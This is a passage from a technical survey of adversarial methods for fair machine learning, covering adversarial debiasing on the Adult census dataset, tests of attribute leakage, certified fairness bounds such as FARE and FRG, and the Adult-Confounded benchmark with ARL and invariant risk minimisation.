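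In their first runs on Adult, Zhang and colleagues had trouble with local minima, settings that a large change would improve but no small change does. The models also often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, which was the goal. Raising the adversary's weight, λ, over time helped. They set λ = √t, where t counts the training steps, and made the classifier's step size proportional to 1/t. Between step 100 and step 10,000, the adversary's weight relative to income prediction rises from 10 to 100, but the step size shrinks to a hundredth. The adversary's absolute effect per step, proportional to 1/√t, therefore falls to a tenth.

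### What the proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that if both models converge, access to Ŷ does not lower the adversary's loss. The adversary could always make its predictions without Ŷ, so its loss at convergence is no higher than it would be without Ŷ. The loss is also no lower, because the classifier could make Ŷ useless by giving everyone the same output, and at convergence that change cannot raise the adversary's loss. On Adult, the loss is therefore about 0.635 for demographic parity, as before, and about 0.61 for equalized odds, the lowest an adversary can reach from Y alone. If the adversary is also the best possible one, the fairness criterion holds exactly.

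Both steps of the argument infer that if no small change helps, no large change would either. This requires the adversary's loss to be convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the classifier's weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of neural networks violate these assumptions. Concavity fails even for the simple logistic regression they used on Adult. For fixed adversary weights, the adversary's loss stays bounded however large the classifier's weights grow, and a concave function can do that only if it is constant.

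The proof also assumes that training converges, which was difficult to achieve in practice. Zhang and colleagues describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy", and report that wrong settings quickly lead to divergence. The evidence that the method works on Adult therefore comes from the experiment rather than the proof.

### The Adult results in full

The classifier was a logistic regression on all the columns except fnlwgt, including sex, with age divided into bands. The adversary first sharpened the predicted probability by multiplying its log-odds by a learned factor of at least 1. With a factor of 10, for example, predictions of 60% and 40% become 98% and 2%. This let the adversary respond to the yes-or-no decision, on which equalized odds is measured. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier once with the adversary and once without, and published the counts for all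 16,281 people in the standard test set.

| People in the test set | Women, ordinary | Women, adversarial | Men, ordinary | Men, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners, predicted high | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| High earners, predicted low | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| Low earners, predicted high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| Low earners, predicted low | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |

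The ordinary model correctly classifies 325 + 4,711 + 2,062 + 6,907 = 14,005 people, or 86.0%. The adversarial model correctly classifies 13,756, or 84.5%. The ordinary model's false negative rate, the share of high earners it misses, is 265/590 = 44.9% for women and 1,194/3,256 = 36.7% for men. The other rates are calculated the same way.

| Measure | Ordinary: women / men | Gap | Adversarial: women / men | Gap |
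|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 44.9% / 36.7% | 8.2 points | 44.6% / 43.5% | 1.1 points |
| False positive rate | 2.5% / 9.2% | 6.7 points | 6.5% / 7.0% | 0.5 points |
| Share predicted high | 8.2% / 25.4% | 17.2 points | 11.8% / 21.9% | 10.0 points |
| Accuracy | 92.9% / 82.6% | 10.3 points | 89.4% / 82.1% | 7.3 points |

The method nearly achieved equalized odds. It lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, about a sixth of the ordinary model's gain over predicting a low income for everyone. The demographic parity gap is still 10.0 points, mainly because the groups' base rates differ by 19.1 points in the test set. A model with similar error rates would have a gap of about 9.4 points even if it satisfied equalized odds exactly.

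Zhang and colleagues tested the two remaining error gaps and found neither statistically significant, with p-values of 0.62 for false negatives and 0.25 for false positives. The false negative result is weak evidence of equality, because the data include so few high-earning women that the 95% confidence interval runs from a rate about three points lower for women to one about five points higher. The result also comes from a single training run of an unstable method. They also list error rates for the model of Beutel and colleagues, but the comparison is hard to use. In their list, the adversary widens the false positive gap from 7 to 15 points, which conflicts with what Beutel and colleagues reported.

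### Who bears the change

The adversarial model correctly predicts a high income for 222 fewer men and two more women. It wrongly predicts a high income for 164 fewer men and 193 more women. In total, it predicts a high income for 386 fewer men and 195 more women.

The gap in false negative rates narrowed by 7.2 points, 6.8 of them because the adversarial model misses more high-earning men. Accuracy fell more for women than for men, to 89.4%, which is barely better than the 89.1% the model would get by predicting a low income for every woman.

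Equalized odds is part of the explanation. The ordinary model finds 55% of high-earning women while flagging 2.5% of low-earning women. To find a similar share of high-earning men, the adversarial model flags 7% of low-earning men. This suggests that the columns separate high from low earners better among women than among men. If so, equalizing the error rates requires the model to make avoidable mistakes about women.

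The adversarial model predicted high incomes for 195 more women than the ordinary model did, but correctly identified only two more high earners, which is oddly few. The ordinary model predicted low incomes for 4,976 women, of whom 265 were high earners, so picking 195 of these women at random would have added about ten high earners. Lowering the cut-off for women should have added many more, since the women just below it are the most likely of this group to have high incomes. The adversarial model must therefore have ranked women in a different order, in addition to predicting high incomes for more of them.

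Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, examine when this side effect is justified. In one of their examples, women and men with the same education deserve the same score, but biased data lower every woman's score by 10%. A woman then needs a deserved score of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, to reach a cut-off of 0.5. The bias doesn't change the order among women, so a lower cut-off for women corrects it completely. Goethals and colleagues prove that reordering people within a group makes sense only if the data also misrank people within that group, for example by undervaluing mothers compared with other women.

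The order may also depend on chance. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained an adversarial method for demographic parity on Adult ten times and compared its predictions with those of the original model. On average, a run changed the predictions for 11.55% of people, but only 4.15% of people had their predictions changed in every run. Most people affected in a typical run therefore kept their original prediction in at least one other. Zhang and colleagues' counts show that at least 581 predictions changed, but cannot reveal whether two women swapped predictions, because a swap would leave every total the same.

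### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to mean achieving fairness by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-off group down to the level of the worse-off. They argue that common fairness measures encourage this because they capture only the gap between groups. The 222 high-earning men are a clear case of levelling down. If the prediction decides who gets a loan, they lose an offer they qualified for, and only two more qualified women get one.

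The objection comes from moral philosophy, where Derek Parfit used it against the view that equality is good in itself. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) presents the argument that reducing inequality is not desirable if it requires bringing the better-off group down to the level of the worse-off.

Whether the Adult result is levelling down depends partly on how a positive prediction affects people. If any loan offer is a benefit, women as a group gained, because 195 more of them receive one. If an offer to someone who cannot repay is a burden, the 193 additional low-earning women were harmed. If the labels reflect unfair pay, counting some of these women as errors repeats the injustice. As for the men, if the ordinary model found more high earners because it treated being a man as a sign of high income, they lost an advantage they had no special claim to. These arguments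 don't explain why the model added fewer high-earning women than a random draw would have.

Another defence of levelling down is scarcity, since a bank that can make only a fixed number of loans must refuse some men if it wants to accept more women. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates the levelling down that limited resources require from the levelling down that a fairness method adds by changing how many people it selects. The second kind occurred on Adult, where the total number of positive predictions fell from 3,204 to 3,013. Men lost 386 and women gained 195, so 191 of the positive predictions men lost were not passed on to women. Other methods change the total much more. Goethals and colleagues found that one method predicted a high income for 0.5% of people in Adult and another for 39.3%, while the true share is 23.9%. Comparing the accuracy of two such models does little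 to show which would serve a bank with a fixed budget.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose "levelling up", which sets a minimum rate that every group must reach. On Adult, one could require the model to find at least 63.3% of high earners in each group, the rate the ordinary model achieves for men. It would then have to find 374 high-earning women instead of 325, without having to miss more men, but it would produce more false positives among women. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that levelling up is a family of criteria, because someone must still decide what has to reach the minimum. A minimum true positive rate, for example, doesn't limit false positives. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests still requiring equality but adding a baseline for each group, so that no group ends up worse off than without a fairness requirement. However,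 if the number of loans is fixed and each loan counts as a benefit, no model can give women more and leave men at their baseline.

### Stronger links between sex and income

In the original Adult data, the correlation between sex and the income label is 0.21. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, studied the effect of raising it to chosen values, such as 0.5 or 0.8, by changing income labels while keeping everyone's features the same. They aimed for demographic parity. To measure it, they took the shares of men and women predicted positive and divided the smaller by the larger, so 1 is perfect parity.

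Their theoretical argument explains why a high correlation defeats the rule without a projection. To first order, one step of size μ changes the adversary's loss by

μ · (λ · ‖∇L_A‖² − ∇L_A · ∇L_Y).

The first term is the deliberate push against the adversary, and the second is a side effect of improving the income predictions. When nearly all women have the low label and nearly all men the high one, almost any change that improves the income predictions also reveals sex, so the second term is large. If it exceeds the first, the adversary's loss falls at every step, and training never reaches a fair model. In the example with two weights, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.06. The projection removes the second term, so the adversary's loss rises at any λ above zero.

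In the experiments, the projected rule gave a better ratio than the ordinary rule at every correlation, including the original 0.21. After 50 training steps, the ordinary rule had not reached a high ratio on any of the datasets. The setting of λ probably exaggerates the difference, because the ordinary rule depends on λ to counteract the adversary and the projection does not. In the runs that Celis and Keswani plot over time, λ was 0.1/√t, so it had fallen to 0.01 by step 100. The methods in the previous section used much larger weights and narrowed the gaps on Adult without a projection.

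This schedule runs in the opposite direction from Zhang and colleagues' λ = √t. Celis and Keswani tried ten rates of decay and found that accuracy and the ratio hardly changed. This may be because they also penalised the difference between the groups' average scores directly, and kept the most accurate model that had reached a chosen ratio at any point in training. They also gave the classifier a feature that was either random noise or the same for everyone. As the correlation rose, the classifier put relatively more weight on this feature, as one would expect if parity leaves it little else to use.

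Celis and Keswani also ran a library implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method. At the three highest correlations, it predicted a low income for everybody, which satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds but is useless. The failure shows how fragile the training is. However, the comparison is not quite even, because Zhang and colleagues designed their Adult adversary for equalized odds, while Celis and Keswani scored it on demographic parity. The difference matters because a high correlation rules out accurate predictions under demographic parity but not under equalized odds.

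These data are not confounded in the sense used for Adult-Confounded. Celis and Keswani used the relabelled datasets for both training and testing, so relying on sex helps a model in both. Their results therefore concern whether training reaches a fair model, not whether hiding sex helps when the association between sex and the label changes at test time.

Celis and Keswani add a bound on the number of training steps needed, which Zhang and colleagues lacked. One of the bound's assumptions is that neither the adversary's gradient nor the prediction gradient is ever larger than a fixed multiple of the other. If the adversary's gradient shrinks to zero, the prediction gradient must therefore do the same. This assumption fails in the case that matters, when a fair model could become more accurate by becoming less fair.

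### A version with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tried to make training more stable by using a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a smooth curve for each connection. An ordinary neural network instead learns a number for each connection and applies a fixed curve to the sums. They argue that the smoothness of the learned curves keeps gradients from changing abruptly. Despite the paper's title, their adversary receives the classifier's output, as in Zhang and colleagues' design, but their training rule has no projection term.

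They also let λ depend on the results. After each pass through the data, they compute the ratio p between the groups' shares of positive predictions and compare it with a target τ:

λ ← λ + 0.04 · (τ − p)/τ.

With a target of 0.9 and a ratio of 0.45, λ rises by 0.02. It falls once the ratio exceeds the target. It always stays between 0.1 and 1, and its final values were between 0.21 and 0.49. In Zhang and colleagues' method, λ grows without limit.

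Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague report no results on Adult. They used two datasets of applications to study computer science at the University of California, Irvine, one with 4,442 applications and the other with 26,243. The protected attributes were low family income and being the first in the family to attend university. On the smaller dataset, the new networks reached 74.5% to 74.9% accuracy, compared with 70.2% to 74.1% for ordinary networks trained against an adversary. The ordinary networks had better ratios, however, at 0.94 to nearly 1, compared with 0.86 to 0.93. On the larger dataset, the best new network reached 82.5% accuracy with ratios above 0.99, while the ordinary networks reached at most 78.6% accuracy.

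The fairness figures are inconsistent, however. A ratio of 0.9925 implies that the two shares differ by less than one percentage point, but the same row of results gives a demographic parity gap of 3.2 points. The new networks' training loss also spiked sharply, so the smoother curves did not remove the instability.

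## Testing whether the protected attribute is really hidden

When an adversary fails to predict sex from Z, either Z contains no information about sex or the adversary has not found it. To check which is true, researchers freeze the encoder after training, compute Z for everyone and train a new classifier to predict sex from Z. If the classifier predicts sex for unseen people better than is possible without Z, then Z contains information about sex. Comparing the classifier's accuracy with the adversary's final score shows how far that score can be trusted.

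A successful new classifier proves leakage. An unsuccessful one proves much less, because another design or more data might have succeeded.

### An adversary at chance, a new classifier above it

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets. Their encoder mapped each tweet to Z, and a classifier used Z to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary behind a gradient reversal layer predicted the author's race, gender or age. They used about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation, with equal numbers in each group, so random guessing was 50% accurate.

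The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there. In the experiment on sentiment and race, it stood at 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. A new classifier of exactly the same design, trained on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. The other experiments gave similar results:

| Task / hidden attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with one |
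|---|---|---|
| Sentiment / race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention / race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention / gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention / age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed only between a sixth and three fifths of the accuracy in excess of 50%. On 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder, the new classifier predicted race even more accurately, at 59.7%.

These percentages do not carry over to Adult. Tweets contain many rare words, and Elazar and Goldberg found that rarer words appeared in the tweets from which the author's race could still be predicted. Their race labels also came from a model that had used the tweets' words, which makes race unusually easy to predict from the text. However, Feng and colleagues also saw a gap between the adversary and a new classifier on Adult when they tried earlier adversarial methods.

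### Why the adversary misses what a new classifier finds

One possible cause is overfitting, since the encoder might have learned to hide race only in the tweets it trained on. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training new classifiers on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. These classifiers still reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy, so the encoder's representations contained information about race even for the training tweets.

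The adversary may also be too weak. The new classifier had the same design as the adversary, so size cannot explain the original gap, but a larger adversary might still have forced the encoder to remove more. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, which reduced the leakage of gender but not of race in the sentiment task. Raising λ gave uneven results, and at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier learned nothing. Training against five adversaries at once, each with different starting weights, lowered the accuracy of predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task.

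A more general explanation is that each time the adversary improves, the encoder changes Z in whatever way most increases the adversary's loss at its current weights. The adversary is therefore always somewhat out of date, whereas a new classifier can train on a fixed Z for as long as necessary.

In the worst case the two models go round in circles. Suppose the encoder passes on sex with strength x. A positive x gives men higher values of Z, a negative x gives them lower values, and x = 0 reveals nothing. The adversary gives Z a weight y, and its success is x · y. If the encoder lowers this product while the adversary raises it, each step of size μ is

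x ← x − μ · y,  y ← y + μ · x.

Both models stop changing only at x = y = 0, where sex is hidden. From any other starting point, the pair circles this solution and slowly drifts away from it, with each step multiplying x² + y² by 1 + μ². Over a full circle, x · y is positive about as often as negative, so the adversary appears to perform at chance on average, although x is hardly ever zero. To predict sex, a new classifier only has to learn which sign x had when the encoder was frozen. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti, 2021) describes such rotation as a known defect of this kind of training, which then needs very small steps to converge.

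### Adversaries that need no training

If a formula gives the adversary's best possible weights for any encoder, the adversary cannot lag behind. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) presents a method called SARL, which has such a formula because it uses linear regression with squared error for both the adversary and the income predictor.

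Take the simple case where the features are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. Let c_Y list each feature's covariance with income and c_A its covariance with sex. If the encoder keeps a single direction u, of length 1, then Z = u · X, and the smallest errors that linear regression can reach are

J_Y = Var(Y) − (u · c_Y)²  and  J_A = Var(A) − (u · c_A)².

The encoder minimises (1 − λ) · J_Y − λ · J_A, with λ between 0 and 1. The best u is an eigenvector of a matrix built from c_Y and c_A, which standard software finds directly. As λ approaches 1, u becomes the direction closest to c_Y among those perpendicular to c_A. In that limit, with two features, c_Y = (0.4, 0.2) and c_A = (0.3, 0.3), the encoder subtracts the second feature from the first, which cancels their links with sex and keeps part of the link with income.

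With one binary label and one binary protected attribute, the encoder needs to output only one number. On Adult, SARL compressed the fourteen columns to a single number and gave the sex column almost no weight. A kernel version, which uses each person's similarity to the training examples and so can learn nonlinear patterns, did no better.

A linear adversary detects only correlation, so Z could still reveal sex through a difference in spread. Feng and colleagues' linear critic has the same weakness. OptNet-ARL (2021) addresses this with kernel ridge regression, which can detect curved patterns and has an exact solution. The encoder is a neural network, and its gradients pass through the formula for that solution. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of people, so OptNet-ARL applies the formula to small batches.

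In both papers, the final test on Adult used newly trained classifiers, and the one that guessed sex was a neural network:

| Representation | Income accuracy | Accuracy in guessing sex | Reported leakage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 85.0% | 85.0% | 17.6 |
| SARL | 84.1% | 67.4% | 0.0 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.61% ± 0.38 | 67.08% ± 0.48 | 0.40 |
| OptNet-ARL | 83.81% ± 0.23 | 67.38% ± 0.00 | 0.00 |

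The last two rows differ in income-prediction accuracy by less than the variation between runs. The reported leakage is the difference between the accuracy of predicting sex and 67.4%, the accuracy of labeling everyone a man. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that OptNet-ARL leaks almost nothing about sex. They attribute the small loss in accuracy to a correlation of only 0.03 between income and sex in Adult, but the actual correlation is 0.21.

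### Why 67% is weak evidence

The standard deviation of 0.00 suggests that all five separately trained classifiers predicted "man" for everyone, since otherwise they would be very unlikely to get exactly the same number of people right. This happens whenever men outnumber women at every value of Z, and Z can meet that condition and still contain a lot of information about sex.

The income label carries information about sex that accuracy fails to detect. In the standard test set, 85% of high earners and 61% of low earners are men. Because men are the majority in both groups, someone who knows only a person's income label should guess "man" either way. That guess is right 66.7% of the time, the same as for someone who guesses without knowing the label.

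A more extreme code would assign 1 to half the men and 0 to everybody else. The group with a 0 would contain 5,430 men and 5,421 women, so the best guess would still always be "man". But an employer who hired everyone with a 1 would hire half the men and no women.

Three other measures detect the information in these cases. Balanced accuracy averages the share of men and the share of women whom a guesser identifies correctly, so always answering "man" scores 50%. Mutual information is the amount by which Z lowers the best possible adversary's cross-entropy loss, and it is zero only if Z and A are independent. The third is the largest demographic parity gap that any classifier trained on Z could have. The table shows all three for the standard test set, calculated from the counts that Zhang and colleagues published for their two models.

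| What the guesser knows | Best accuracy | Best balanced accuracy | Mutual information | Largest parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| True income | 66.7% | 59.5% | 0.025 | 19.1 points |
| The ordinary model's prediction | 66.7% | 58.6% | 0.023 | 17.2 points |
| The adversarial model's prediction | 66.7% | 55.0% | 0.008 | 10.0 points |
| The code for half the men | 66.7% | 75.0% | 0.174 | 50.0 points |

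The plain accuracy test would find no leakage even in the predictions of a model trained without regard to fairness. The results for SARL and OptNet-ARL do show that their representations reveal less about sex than the original features, from which a classifier predicts sex with 85% accuracy. But the parity gap could still be many points, and neither results table reports it.

Distance from the majority rate can also mislead when accuracy falls below that rate. Sadeghi and colleagues list another method with 65.5% accuracy in predicting sex, 1.9 points below the majority rate, and count the difference as leakage. The lower score may only mean that the classifier performed badly.

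The best balanced accuracy and the largest parity gap can each be calculated from the other. *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) relates them through the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all values of Z, of the absolute difference between the shares of men and women with that value. This distance equals 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1. It is also the largest parity gap that any classifier on Z can have, because LAFTR's bound rules out a larger one and the best guesser of sex is itself a classifier on Z whose gap reaches that bound.

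To estimate balanced accuracy fairly, one must train the new classifier for that measure, for example by counting each woman twice. Otherwise it will learn to answer "man" for everyone. One can also balance the data, but the choice of what to balance changes what the test measures. In some experiments, Elazar and Goldberg trained the encoder on data in which 80% of positive tweets came from one group and 80% of negative tweets came from the other. They then trained and tested the new classifier on data with equal numbers in all four combinations, so that it could not guess the group from the sentiment alone. On Adult, balancing sex and income this way would suit a test for equalized odds but not one for demographic parity. The same is true of balancing an adversary's training data.

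Shen and colleagues stress that hiding sex in the population as a whole does not guarantee equalized odds. Suppose half of men and half of women have high incomes, and the representation Z is 1 for high-earning men and low-earning women and 0 for everyone else. Half of each sex then has Z = 1, so Z alone gives no information about sex. Among high earners, however, Z separates men from women perfectly. A classifier that predicts a high income when Z = 1 finds all the high-earning men and none of the high-earning women. Shen and colleagues also prove that such gaps stay small if Z both hides sex and predicts income well, but the Z in this example does not predict income well.

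### A certificate for every later classifier

Any classifier trained to guess the protected attribute gives only a lower bound on the largest parity gap. A guarantee that covers every later classifier, like the one LAFTR is meant to provide, needs an upper bound. For a neural encoder with continuous outputs, nobody can compute an upper bound from a finite sample without further assumptions. Earlier methods assumed, for example, that the data follow a known distribution or that users of the representation train only certain kinds of classifier.

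Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, solved the problem by restricting the encoder to a finite number of outputs. Their encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into leaves through a series of questions about their features, and everyone in a leaf receives the same Z. The best guesser is then a matter of counting. Suppose a tree has three leaves:

| Leaf | Share of all men | Share of all women | Best guess for balanced accuracy |
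|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | Woman |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | Either |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | Man |

If the guesser predicts "man" in leaf 2, it correctly identifies 50% of men and 60% of women. Its balanced accuracy is 55%, so no classifier on these leaves can have a parity gap above 2 × 55% − 100% = 10 points.

These shares are estimates from a sample, and the certificate has to allow for bad luck in the sampling. The procedure has four steps.

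1. Use the training data to put limits on the proportions of men and women in the population.
2. Use validation data, which played no part in building the tree, to put limits on the proportions of men and women in each leaf. Together with the limits from step 1, these give a number t for each leaf, the most it could plausibly contribute to the best guesser's balanced accuracy.
3. Average t over the n people in the test data, and add a margin for the uncertainty in the sizes of the leaves.
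4. Double the result and subtract 1.

Steps 1 and 2 use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is valid for a proportion at any sample size. The margin in step 3 comes from Hoeffding's inequality and equals

(largest t − smallest t) · √(ln(1/ε) / 2n),

where ε is the permitted chance of error in that step. With 10,000 people, ε = 0.01 and values of t that differ by 0.5, the margin is 0.008, which adds about 1.5 points to the certified gap. Small leaves cost more. If a leaf contains 50 men and 50 women from the validation data, its true proportion of men could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. The permitted errors of all the steps add up to 5%, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

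To build a tree with a small gap, Jovanović and colleagues choose each question to minimise

(1 − γ) · G_Y + γ · (0.5 − G_A),

averaged over the resulting leaves in proportion to their size. G is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of high earners for G_Y and of men for G_A. The first term favours leaves in which nearly everyone has the same income level. The second is lowest when every leaf has the same proportion of men. The setting γ plays the part of λ.

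The certificate applies to any classifier the buyer trains and any data distribution, as long as the sample consists of independent draws from the population where the model will be used. Jovanović and colleagues tested it on newer census data and on medical insurance records rather than on Adult. In one example from the insurance records, where the protected attribute was age, the measured gap was 26.2 points and the certified limit was 39.1. They then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Several had much larger gaps than the original classifier, but all stayed below 39.1 points. The restriction makes people in the same leaf indistinguishable, which reduces accuracy. Even the most accurate trees were up to 1.5 points less accurate than a model trained on the original features.

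### A limit that the user chooses

With FARE, the data owner trains an encoder and then learns what parity gap can be certified. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses this order with a method called FRG. The user first chooses the largest acceptable parity gap ε and the acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. FRG then returns either an encoder that meets these terms or a message that it found none.

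FRG sets aside 10% of the training data for a final test. On the other 90%, it trains an encoder and a decoder under a penalty that depends on whether the encoder seems likely to pass, and then trains an adversary to predict A from the finished Z. In the final test, the adversary predicts the sex of the people set aside. FRG compares the share of men and the share of women that the adversary classifies as men, and uses Student's t-test to compute a confidence interval for the difference. The encoder passes if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε. FRG runs this test only once, because if it kept trying new encoders until one passed, an unfair encoder would eventually pass by luck.

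On Adult, Luo and colleagues set the allowed failure rate δ to 0.1 and the limit ε to 4, 8, 12 and 16 points, and trained every method on 20 random training sets. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs, and returned an encoder in at least 90%. LAFTR and several other methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data, especially when the new task was to predict sex and ε was small. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε, and its classifiers tended to be less accurate than FRG's. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10% or less at 95% confidence, because even a method with no failures could have a true failure rate of up to 14%.

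Strict limits reduced predictive performance. With ε at 3.5 points and δ at 0.01, the most useful encoders on Adult reached an AUC of 0.59. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, so guessing gives 0.50. The result also depended on a safety factor that widens the interval during training to allow for overfitting. With the factor at 1.5 or below, FRG found no solution in any run, and at 2.25 or above, the AUC was 0.50.

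FRG's guarantee, unlike FARE's, holds only if the adversary achieves the largest possible parity gap. Luo and colleagues use a trained network as that adversary. If the network minimises plain cross-entropy, the larger number of men in Adult can again hide a gap. Given only the true income, a perfectly trained network would classify everyone as a man, and the measured gap would be zero. The average probability of being a man that it assigns would differ by only 4.5 points between men and women, although an adversary could achieve a gap of 19.1 points from income. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the assumption with a bound based on mutual information, but the bound was so loose that the encoders were of little use.

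Like FARE, FRG assumes that the data come from the population where the model will be used. Luo and colleagues point out that a change in the labels alone would not invalidate the guarantee, because demographic parity does not depend on the labels. But confounded training data usually differ in more than the labels. If the sample was selected by both sex and income, the men and women in it also differ in education, jobs and hours from those the model will be used on, so a certificate computed on the sample no longer applies.

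## Adult-Confounded, where group correlations reverse at test time

In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) built Adult-Confounded by selecting people on both group and income. Group membership almost determines income in the training data, but the relationship is reversed in the test data. A model that relies on group membership therefore performs very well in training and fails at test.

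### How Creager and colleagues built it

Adult-Confounded is a resampled version of Adult with four subgroups, defined by sex and by whether a person's race is Black. Each subgroup was resampled to reach a share of high earners chosen for it, keeping its size and the standard split into training and test sets.

| Subgroup | High earners, original training / test | High earners, Adult-Confounded training | High earners, Adult-Confounded test |
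|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men | 31% / 30% | 94% | 6% |
| Non-Black women | 11% / 12% | 6% | 94% |
| Black men | 19% / 16% | 94% | 6% |
| Black women | 6% / 4% | 6% | 94% |

Resampling changes how often each person appears, but not anyone's features or label. In the training data, a high-earning non-Black man appears on average 0.94/0.31 ≈ 3 times as often as before, and a low-earning one 0.06/0.69 ≈ 0.09 times as often.

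The chosen shares are the same for Black and non-Black people, so the association between group and income comes entirely from sex. Since two thirds of the people are men, the overall share of high earners falls from 65% in training to 35% at test. Predicting a low income for everyone would be correct for 65% of the test set, a useful baseline for the results below.

The test set also contains many repeats. About 5,100 of its entries, nearly a third, are copies of just 590 high-earning women from the original test set. Anything unusual about these women therefore counts several times over.

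### Why ordinary training learns the shortcut

Predicting a high income for every man and a low income for every woman is right 94% of the time in training and 6% of the time at test. Other features do not correct this rule much. Resampling leaves the mix of features within each combination of subgroup and income unchanged, so it multiplies every non-Black man's odds of a high income by the same factor:

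(0.94/0.06) / (0.31/0.69) ≈ 35.

A man whose education, job and hours gave him a 10% chance of a high income in the original data has a 79% chance in the confounded training data. For a non-Black woman, the odds roughly halve, so a 60% chance becomes 44%. A model that minimises average error should therefore predict a high income for the man and a low one for the woman. Deleting the sex column would not prevent this, because proxies for sex would remain.

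### What an adversary that guesses sex would remove

An encoder trained to hide sex could not use the shortcut, but it would also lose most of what predicts income. In the confounded training data, a person's sex can be guessed from income alone with 94% accuracy, so almost anything that predicts income also reveals sex, as in Celis and Keswani's relabelled data.

If Z is independent of sex, any classifier on Z must satisfy demographic parity, which limits its training accuracy to 71%. It can reach 71% only by predicting a high income for 94% of each group, and predicting a high income for everyone already gives 65%. A model that predicts high incomes this often would also do badly at test, where most people are low earners.

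This argument is a deduction, since Creager and colleagues did not run a sex-guessing adversary on Adult-Confounded. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue more generally that forcing a representation to have the same distribution in every environment can impose the wrong kind of invariance when the distribution of the label changes. The deduction does not apply to adversaries designed for equalized odds, which also receive the true income, because resampling barely changes the differences between men and women with the same income.

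### Reweighting the people a model gets wrong

Creager and colleagues compared two methods that do not need group labels. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) presents one of them, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), for organisations that are not allowed to collect protected attributes. American lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants about race or sex. ARL aims to improve predictions for the worst-off group rather than to close gaps between groups.

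The adversary h reads a person's features and true label and outputs a number between 0 and 1. With ℓ for the classifier's loss on one person and n for the number of people, the objective is

min over g, max over h: Σᵢ ωᵢ · ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ωᵢ = 1 + n · h(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ h(xⱼ, yⱼ).

The adversary succeeds by giving high weights ω to people whom the classifier predicts badly, and the classifier must then improve its predictions for them. If h is 1 for a third of people and 0 for the rest, that third gets a weight of 4 and everyone else gets a weight of 1. Lahoti and colleagues found that the weights on the original Adult data clustered around these two values.

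The adversary is linear, so it can raise the weights only of people whom a simple rule picks out. This limits how much weight it can put on isolated outliers, although wrong labels still reduced performance in tests. The method also relies on the features and labels revealing the groups. They do in Adult, where a linear model could predict sex from them with 84% accuracy.

On the original Adult data, ARL raised the AUC from 0.898 to 0.907 overall and from 0.875 to 0.942 for the smallest group. These figures do not measure demographic parity or equalized odds.

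### Invariant risk minimisation and the search for a split

The other method builds on invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with photographs of cows, mostly on green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. A model trained in the ordinary way may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. If the photographs come from two countries and the link between cows and pastures is stronger in one, the difference shows that the link is unreliable.

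IRM calls such sources of data environments. It looks for a representation on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment:

min over f and g: Σₑ Rₑ(g∘f), provided that g minimises Rₑ(g∘f) in every environment e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and g∘f means applying the encoder f and then the classifier g. Because this is hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. If F(X) is the model's output in log-odds, they minimise

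Σₑ [ Rₑ(F) + λ · (d/dw Rₑ(w·F) at w = 1)² ].

The number w scales all the log-odds. If the derivative is negative, more confident predictions would lower the loss in that environment, and if it is positive, less confident predictions would. The penalty is zero when rescaling would not lower the loss in any environment.

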